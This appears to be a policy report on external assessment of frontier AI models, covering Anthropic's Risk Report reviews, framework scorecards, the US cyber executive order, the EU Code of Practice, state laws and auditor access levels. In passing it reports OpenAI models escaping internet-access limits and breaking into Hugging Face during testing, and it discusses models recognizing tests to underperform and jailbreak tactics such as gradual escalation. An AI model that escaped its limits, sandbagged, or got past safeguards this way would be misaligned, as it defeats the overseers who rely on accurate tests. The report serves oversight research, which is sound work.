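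The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also judge the redactions, including whether a disagreement depends on something the public can't see. They can't disclose confidential details, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

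#### When the review happens

External reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The executives will already have approved the report and made their decision, though a review could lead them to reconsider. Anthropic hopes that the external review will eventually be finished before the board and the trust begin theirs, and may later require this.

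Risk Reports also appear every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic started using a highly capable model the day after a coverage date, it could publish that report 30 days later and the next one six months after that. The model could then be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report had to cover it. If the model posed significantly greater risks, Anthropic would have to publish its own analysis much sooner, but the external review rule applies only to Risk Reports.

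#### The trust's request and the annual check

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of all or part of a Risk Report in any of the four cases, and Anthropic must then arrange one. Anthropic added this power in April 2026, along with the trust's right to approve reviewers. The power to request a review is the policy's best protection against a mistaken or self-serving conclusion that a model is not highly capable, because the trust can use it regardless of that conclusion. But the trust has to decide to use it, and the review can stay private.

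Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year, regardless of its models' capabilities, to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that Anthropic published a report late, for example, but would not assess whether the report's conclusions about the danger were correct.

### Has the rule taken effect?

Anthropic does not appear to have announced a mandatory review, but it has come close to needing one. The August 2026 Risk Report arguably met the redaction condition, because public readers could not tell whether an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 meant 1.2 or the 1.97 that METR calculated from private figures. However, Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, so a review was not required. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned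 towards the same conclusion.

METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway. The smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. For the review of the section on automated research, METR also had extensive other private data, and Anthropic could redact non-public information.

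These reviews are the closest thing to a pilot of the mandatory process. METR had more access for its review of automated research than the rule requires. Jurkovic and colleagues had less freedom in their misalignment review than the rule provides, since it gives Anthropic no veto. The reviews came out 67 and 83 days after the Risk Report. If METR received the report around when it was published, 30 days may be too short for a thorough review.

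On November 10, the day after its verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic amended its share-offering documents. Zinner reports that the company "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

It is unclear whether this makes any existing model "highly capable". The review rule applies to models that cross the threshold, but one of the two ways to meet the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which is not a property of any single model. Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold even though none of the models in its next Risk Report has crossed it. That would be odd, since the policy states that the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of highly capable models.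 A better reading would count the models producing the acceleration.

The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic redacts it heavily, the company will have to either settle the question or have the report reviewed anyway. The trust could also settle the question in practice by requesting a review.

### How firm are the promises?

In December 2025, METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks that AI companies had published. SaferAI scored the same twelve companies on how much they promised in such provisions, and most did poorly.

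The researchers graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% (the framework doesn't mention the practice) through 25% (partial coverage), 50% (moderate) and 75% (good) to 100% (the highest standard). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas, and a second did it for corporate governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

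Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. These are the results for outside involvement:

| What outsiders would do | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Vet or help design capability tests | No more than 25% | None higher |
| Repeat capability tests | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI 25% |
| Verify that security is sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | No other substantive process |
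| Verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42, 25% | Anthropic 10% |
| Vet how the company monitors its safeguards | OpenAI, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind 10%, the rest 0% |
| Repeat stress tests of safeguards | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI 25%, the rest 0–10% |
| Audit the company | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Cohere 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |
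| Publish findings without interference | 0% | All twelve scored 0% |

The last row probably shows the most serious gap, because an outside assessment does little for the public if the developer can suppress it, and no company had promised not to. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The current version would probably score better on this row because it lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, though only for reviews done under the policy's own rule.

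G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored high because it promised annual external audits of its compliance. This suggests that a firm commitment is possible, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The study also notes that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

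The researchers graded whether a commitment existed, not how often or how well companies use outsiders. A company could therefore score well by promising an audit and then hiring a weak auditor. Anthropic's 75% for audits was for a check of procedure only. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had outsiders test important models before release, whatever their frameworks required. But xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, despite having committed to share such results.

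The rankings also depend on what a study counts. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considered practices outside the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Because a company can stop doing anything it never promised, scores based only on the frameworks are best read as a guide to what outsiders can hold it to.

### Should developers keep their discretion?

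Developers have four main arguments for not binding themselves. The first is a shortage of assessors. Anthropic writes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing Risk Reports, and describes its approach as an experiment. A company that promised a review for every model near a threshold might have to choose between delaying a release and hiring an unqualified assessor.

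Security is another concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

Assessment methods are also immature, and if a framework prescribed a particular outside test, that test could soon become saturated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that some discretion may be pragmatic for this reason.

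Finally, a rigid rule can distort the work it governs. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, welcomed both the move toward external review and the end of older requirements that he thought were distorting the company's safety efforts. GovAI describes one such distortion, in which the burden of crossing a threshold under the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

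Williams and Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis of the first version of the new policy, accept some of this but object that the policy requires a review only under narrow conditions and lets Anthropic decide what to redact. They argue that if too few organizations can do this work, a promise to use them would be a "credible demand signal" that helps create more. Without such a promise, an organization would have to hire and train specialists for work that developers could cancel at any time.

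The shortage argument has also weakened. Anthropic introduced its narrow rule in February 2026. By October, after its chief executive had promised stronger outside assessment, Anthropic had given a METR team employee-like access, was working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was talking to several other organizations. Three assessors could probably review one company's Risk Reports two to four times a year, though they can't examine every frontier model in depth. Anthropic has not yet changed its policy to require such reviews.

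Security is a good reason to vet assessors and restrict what they publish, but a weaker reason to make assessment optional. Anthropic's rule would give reviewers a nearly complete report in the cases where the information is most sensitive. But the public loses information when publication is restricted. Because of the redactions in METR's October assessment, readers had to trust METR's conclusions instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent.

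The argument about distortion is the strongest, but it also applies to Anthropic's current rule. That rule is circular because it relies on the company's own tests to determine when a review is required. It also gives the company another reason not to declare its model highly capable, since the declaration triggers the review. Reviews on a fixed schedule, like the existing annual check of procedure, avoid this incentive.

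Immature assessment methods are a better reason for flexibility about how outsiders assess a model than about whether they do. A developer could promise an outside review of every risk assessment and let the reviewers choose the tests. If it could not find a qualified reviewer in time, it could publish whom it had asked and why they had declined. Others could then check whether even a condition such as OpenAI's, that good outside testing must be available, had been met.

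## When do governments and laws call for outside assessment?

Most government rules don't make outside assessment depend on whether a model has a dangerous ability. The European Union starts by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, using training computation as a first guide. Illinois bases its requirement on the size of the company and a schedule. Developers' testing agreements with government institutes mostly cover upcoming releases. A US executive order of June 2026 comes closest to the Frontier Model Forum's idea. It offers government experts early access to models that cross a threshold for cyber ability, though developers can decline to take part.

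| Rule | Main trigger | What outsiders do | Can a developer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber ability | Government agencies examine the model for up to 30 days | Yes, participation is voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Abilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Independent evaluators test the model before it goes on the market | Yes, by not signing or by qualifying for an exemption |
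| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Nothing required | Not applicable |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | An independent auditor checks compliance with the law | No |
| US and UK testing agreements | Mainly an upcoming release | Government testers measure abilities and risks | Yes, by not signing |

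"Operations" are the single arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

### A secret threshold for cyber ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

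1. Federal agencies develop a classified way to measure the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

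Press accounts tend to simplify the last step. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), for example, described access up to 30 days before release, but under the order the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and stay within the order's terms.

LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the 30-day review may be too short to identify some risks. Thirty days is probably enough for a capability assessment, since the Frontier Model Forum estimates that tests of the hardest steps take a couple of weeks. But it leaves much less time to find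 a flaw in the safeguards, fix it and test the fix.

The order covers only cyber ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not qualify if its hacking skills were mediocre.

#### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework. They finished it around that time, and on August 4 White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

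Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log who uses them. Officials asked companies to share versions as close as possible to the ones they will release. This makes the results more relevant to the public product, but it leaves less time to act on them and does little about earlier versions that companies already use internally.

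The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the order makes no such exception. This gap is significant because a developer can add filters to a closed model after release or withdraw it, but can't recall weights that people have already copied. Assessment before release therefore matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

Since the framework is secret, the public can't tell which models the government has examined under it, or what it concluded.

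#### Is it really voluntary?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order invokes none.

But this clause limits only how people may read that section, and the government can still use other powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and the government did not base it on a formal test or agreed threshold.

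OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. At the government's request, it released the model to a small group of partners on June 26 instead of holding the open launch it had planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch in July.

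The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events make the framework voluntary "in name only", because companies have seen what can happen if they displease the government. The center, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but its argument about incentives is still convincing. However, OpenAI was already working with the government before the export controls, so its cooperation wasn't only a reaction to them. Both events also came before the framework was ready, so they are weak evidence of how it has worked since.

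#### One agency sets and applies the threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, nobody outside the process can notice. The federation takes "such a determination" in the order to mean both the threshold and the verdict on a particular model, though the phrase could refer to only one of them.

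There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The NSA also knows things about cyberattacks that private assessors don't, and its director has to consult other officials. These reasons justify keeping the test from the public, but not leaving it to one agency. They also don't explain why the framework itself is secret. The order doesn't classify it, and in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), a White House official said only that unclassified material need not go to everyone.

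The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. This would add a second opinion without revealing the test. But the Defense Department funds several of these centers, and the NSA, the agency they would be checking, is part of that department. The centers would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

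The order partly solves the circularity problem, because the government does the measuring. But the developer still has to submit the model, and a company that wrongly believes its model is weak at hacking has no reason to do so.

### A European duty with two exemptions

The EU expects outside evaluation unless a developer has a reason to leave it out. This rule is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* of the Code applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

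Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's obligations another way. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. In return, they get access to material such as the model's written reasoning and its versions with the fewest safeguards (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

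The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines independence fairly strictly. An independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. But the Code doesn't settle whether an assessor that earns a third of its income from one developer is financially dependent on it.

#### When a model is similar to a safe one

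The first exemption is for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The developer has to show three things:

- It can't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards, and no other evidence, suggests a material increase in risk.

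The exemption applies to each risk separately. A model that is better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at biology could need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The comparison with the predecessor resembles the first stage of the Frontier Model Forum's testing process.

A reference model must have passed a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. But outsiders may never have tested it, so a newer model can be exempt on the basis of an older one even if both assessments relied entirely on the developer's work.

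Saturated tests make the exemption easier to get, since two models that both score near the maximum look equally capable. The three conditions could also let risk build up gradually. If a developer treats a one-point gain as negligible and each new model becomes the reference for the next, the score could rise by eight points over eight models without any outside evaluation. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring a wide safety margin for measurement error. A skeptical regulator could also object to such a chain, but the developer makes the comparison first.

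#### When nobody qualified is available

The second exemption applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The developer can then proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This exemption is understandable, given that Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred people working full-time on outside safety evaluation. But it rewards a developer for searching halfheartedly or offering terms that good evaluators refuse. OpenAI's policy has a similar condition, and OpenAI alone judges whether good testing is available. The EU version is stronger because the developer reports to the AI Office on its external evaluations, so a regulator can at least question a failed search.

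#### Before the market, not before use

Signatories have to complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market, and again in certain circumstances afterwards. During development, they only have to run lighter tests at intervals they choose. These tests don't have to follow the rules in Appendix 3, so they don't require outside evaluators. A developer could use a model internally for months before an outside evaluator tested it.

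### State laws based on size and the calendar

The main requirements of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

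Neither law requires an outside assessment. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. So far, the law has done more to give companies that freedom than to help government check their claims, though public disclosures make it easier to see which companies avoid outside evaluators.

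Illinois's SB 315 has the same requirement to describe the use of third parties, but it also makes large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028, and Illinois is the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The auditor examines compliance with the law, much as Anthropic's annual check examines compliance with its own procedures. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run. But if the company's framework promised only weak tests, the auditor could find full compliance while a dangerous ability went unnoticed. SB 315 therefore makes companies more likely to keep their promises, but it doesn't make those promises more ambitious.

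#### What compute and revenue measure

Anyone with the company's records can check its revenue and training computation without testing the model. That makes these triggers hard to manipulate and avoids the circularity of capability thresholds. But both figures are only loosely related to danger.

If algorithms make computing power three times as effective each year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in one year, 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three. By then, a model as capable as one that all three states now cover would fall below even the EU's lower figure.

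A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because companies keep buying more computing power. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years, most of them far from the frontier, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider capabilities as well.

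The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. But a startup with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell yet could train one of the world's most capable models and fall below the threshold. In California, such a company would still have some lighter obligations.

An annual audit is useful because it happens whatever the developer believes about its models, but it is slow. Anthropic released at least three Mythos models between April and November 2026, so several models could easily come out between one audit and the next.

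### Testing by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026.

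CAISI's agreements provide for tests before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which makes it easier to measure what a model can do. The tests can take place before anyone has shown that a model is near a threshold, so they can reveal an ability that the developer overlooked.

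Their weakness is that they depend on consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI's position in the government is also uncertain. Before the executive order, the New York Times reported that the center had been sidelined, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. The order then gave the NSA the decision on covered models, and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role in designing the process.

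The UK AI Security Institute also tests leading models before release, and it too has no regulation to enforce. Its access to American models may now depend partly on the US government. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners under the US framework, and Conner listed the issue as still unresolved in October. If they can't, British testers might have to wait until a model's public release, which would defeat much of the purpose of their work.

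### One model under every rule

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in annual revenue and already sells a large frontier model. It then trains a smaller, specialized one with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the states'. The new model can break into well-defended computer systems without help. The company doesn't plan to release it and uses it only to look for flaws in its own software.

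No rule would force the company to let outsiders examine this model. The executive order targets this ability, but the company would have to volunteer, and the 30-day review is tied to a release that it isn't planning. In the EU, the model might count as one of the most advanced despite its size, but the company would have to appoint outside evaluators only when it put the model on the market. In the three states, the company meets the size threshold but the model doesn't, assuming Illinois uses the same figures as California. CAISI could test the model under an agreement if the company offered it.

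Changing one fact at a time shows what each trigger responds to.

| Change | Executive order | EU Code | State laws | Testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only if the company volunteers | No outside evaluators | Model too small | Only if the company offers it |
| The company sells access to the model | Review before release, if the company takes part | Outside evaluators, if the model counts as one of the most advanced | Model too small | Probably tested |
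| The company publishes the weights | Excluded, according to press reports | Same as for selling access | Model too small | Possibly tested |
| Training takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, still internal | Only if the company volunteers | Presumed to pose systemic risk, but no outside evaluators yet | Covered, with an annual compliance audit in Illinois | Only if the company offers it |

In the second and third rows, the EU's exemption for similar models wouldn't cover cyberattacks, because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors. The company could still fail to find an evaluator.

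The last row is the only one with a binding outside check on an internal model. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the developers write those summaries themselves, and the Illinois auditor would check procedures, not how well the model can hack.

Models can do damage before release. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) uses the incident to argue that tests before public release miss risks that depend on how developers use and monitor their own models. A law could close part of this gap by covering any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a set score on an independent cyber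 test, whether or not the company plans to release it. Someone outside the company would then need the right to run that test on internal models, and none of these rules grants that right.

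## What does deeper outside scrutiny involve?

When a model is far below a capability threshold, outside assessors mostly check the developer's work. When it is near the threshold, they also test the model with their own methods, and once it passes the threshold, they try to break its safeguards. Each step requires more access to the model, more confidential information and more time. Who pays the assessors and who decides what they can publish also matter more with each step.

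A hypothetical example shows what each kind of scrutiny adds. A developer gives its new model 100 hacking exercises and considers its cyber threshold crossed if a model solves at least 60. The new model solves 57, so the developer reports that the model has not crossed the threshold.

### Checking the developer's result

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessment into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, most simply by running the tests again (replication). Assessors who follow the written procedure often find mistakes in how the developer carried it out. They may also find that the score depends on details such as the wording of a prompt.

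Even without mistakes, chance matters a lot when a score is this close to the threshold. A model that solves each exercise 60% of the time would still solve 57 or fewer in about 30% of single runs. Its average over ten runs would be 57 or lower only about 3% of the time. If nine more runs left the average at 57, the developer would have fairly strong evidence that the model is below 60 on these exercises.

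Replication requires almost the same version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, which developers can't always share. It is worth the effort mainly near a threshold, where a small error can change the decision.

A review of methods examines whether the tests measure the right thing. Hacking exercises may reward skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack real systems, or they may be too hard to detect help that a model could give a beginner. Repeating the exercises and getting 57 again would not reveal either problem. Reviewers work from documents, so they can't catch errors that appear only when the tests run. But a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so this review is worthwhile however far a model is from a threshold. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of this kind, covering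 OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception.

Assessors can also review the whole argument from the test results to the decision. Here the developer reasons that 57 is below 60, so the model has not crossed the threshold and needs no extra safeguards. A reviewer might ask whether better tools could add three points within months of release, or whether the developer ignored another test on which the model did better. The Frontier Model Forum warns of developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This review is most useful when a decision depends on the argument, as it does near or past a threshold. Its weakness is that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may not be how they work in practice.

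### Using different methods

In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose the methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives GPT-5 as an example. Outside teams used their own methods to test the model's ability to work alone for long periods, scheme, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

Assessors might build a realistic company network and see whether the model that scored 57 can break into it. If it fails, two different methods have given the same result, which is more persuasive than ten runs of one method. If it succeeds, the developer's exercises probably missed something.

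The two results may be hard to combine because there is no common scale for comparing break-ins to three out of five networks with 60 out of 100 exercises. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare. The developer and the assessors could avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing beforehand which results would count as crossing the threshold.

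Such tests take a long time to build, and few people are expert both in drawing out a model's abilities and in the field being tested. The tests are hard to justify for a model that scores 20, unless it does well on public benchmarks, but they could easily change the decision for a model that scores 57.

Adversarial testing is the other form of robustness assessment. Testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would, for example by rephrasing a forbidden request or approaching it gradually over a long conversation. They often find that a model trained to refuse can still be made to use its dangerous abilities. This testing is most useful once a model has crossed a threshold and the developer depends on the safeguards. It is already sensible at 57, because the developer may turn on filters as a precaution and the next version may well cross the threshold.

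Testers' failure to break a safeguard proves little by itself. Suppose a competent team has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw in a filter. Three such teams working independently would still all miss it about 34% of the time, and teams that use the same techniques would be even more likely to all miss it. Attackers also have much longer to search, so some flaws will come to light only after release.

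### Supplying missing expertise

In supplementation, outsiders help the developer do its own work. Someone who has broken into real networks might point out that the 100 exercises leave out the hardest part of an attack, such as staying unnoticed. The developer could then add that step before testing the model.

This expertise is worth paying for early, before the developer knows how far its model is from a threshold. Extra staff are more useful later, when testing is most intensive. But supplementing the developer's team does not provide an independent check. If the developer asked the specialist who helped design the exercises whether 57 is a reliable result, the specialist would be judging their own work.

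### What assessors can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides external access into model access, information about the model, and time.

Assessors can have three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and lets assessors train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the model's internal calculations. Assessors can also receive information about the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards.

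The study combines these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What it makes possible | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the option to turn filters off | Basic facts about training and internal tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Finding obvious weaknesses | Minor updates and low-risk models |
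| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed methods of internal tests; non-public settings | At least 20 business days | Stronger elicitation and targeted attacks on safeguards | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal reports; detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | Searching for hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance | Large jumps, when the decision depends on the results |

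At AL1, assessors could repeat the hacking exercises and count the successes. At AL2, they could also train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises from 57 to, say, 70. At AL3, they could look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need white-box access because models may recognize tests.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach of leading developers. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. That may be changing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November to let the research company Goodfire analyze its models' internals.

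#### Days instead of weeks

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week, which is too short for even the lowest access level.

With less than about three weeks, assessors can use existing tests but usually can't design new ones or rerun those that failed. In the example, a week might be enough to repeat the 100 exercises but not to build the realistic network. Short deadlines therefore make outsiders more likely to only confirm existing results, even when a score is near the threshold and independent methods are needed. Some recent agreements allow more time. Apollo's team of six, for instance, will have four months at OpenAI.

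Deeper access can make up for some lost time, because seeing the probabilities behind a model's answers can replace many repeated runs. But assessors also need time to use the extra access. Documentation can't make up for poor access to the model when they are looking for a behavior that only a secret trigger sets off.

### How much confidence a result deserves

Two teams with the same access can do very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. The table applies the levels to the score of 57 and gives rough cost estimates.

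| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors might conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | They found no sign that this model has crossed the threshold | Anything the company concealed; other models |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | The score is reproducible, and the company is selling the model they tested | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sustained concealment |
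| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | No other major model at the company has crossed either | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The same, even if the company is actively trying to deceive them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The higher levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. The score of 57 might be accurate for the public version of the model while an internal version with more tools scores 75. The company could also change the public version after the audit by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Or the filters might work perfectly, but weak security could let someone steal the weights and run the model without the filters.

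They recommend AAL-1 as the basic level for all frontier AI, which they judged achievable in January 2026. For leading companies, they recommend the higher AAL-2, which they expected to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

Several of these researchers work for organizations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. Even so, if their estimates are roughly right, time, qualified people and secrecy are harder to provide than money. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the cutoff in California's and New York's laws, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that revenue.

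### Payment, conflicts and freedom to publish

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter is about embedded assessment, but its five conditions would suit most outside scrutiny near a threshold:

- Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
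- Companies use several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding is secure even if they report some.
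- Evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

#### Payment

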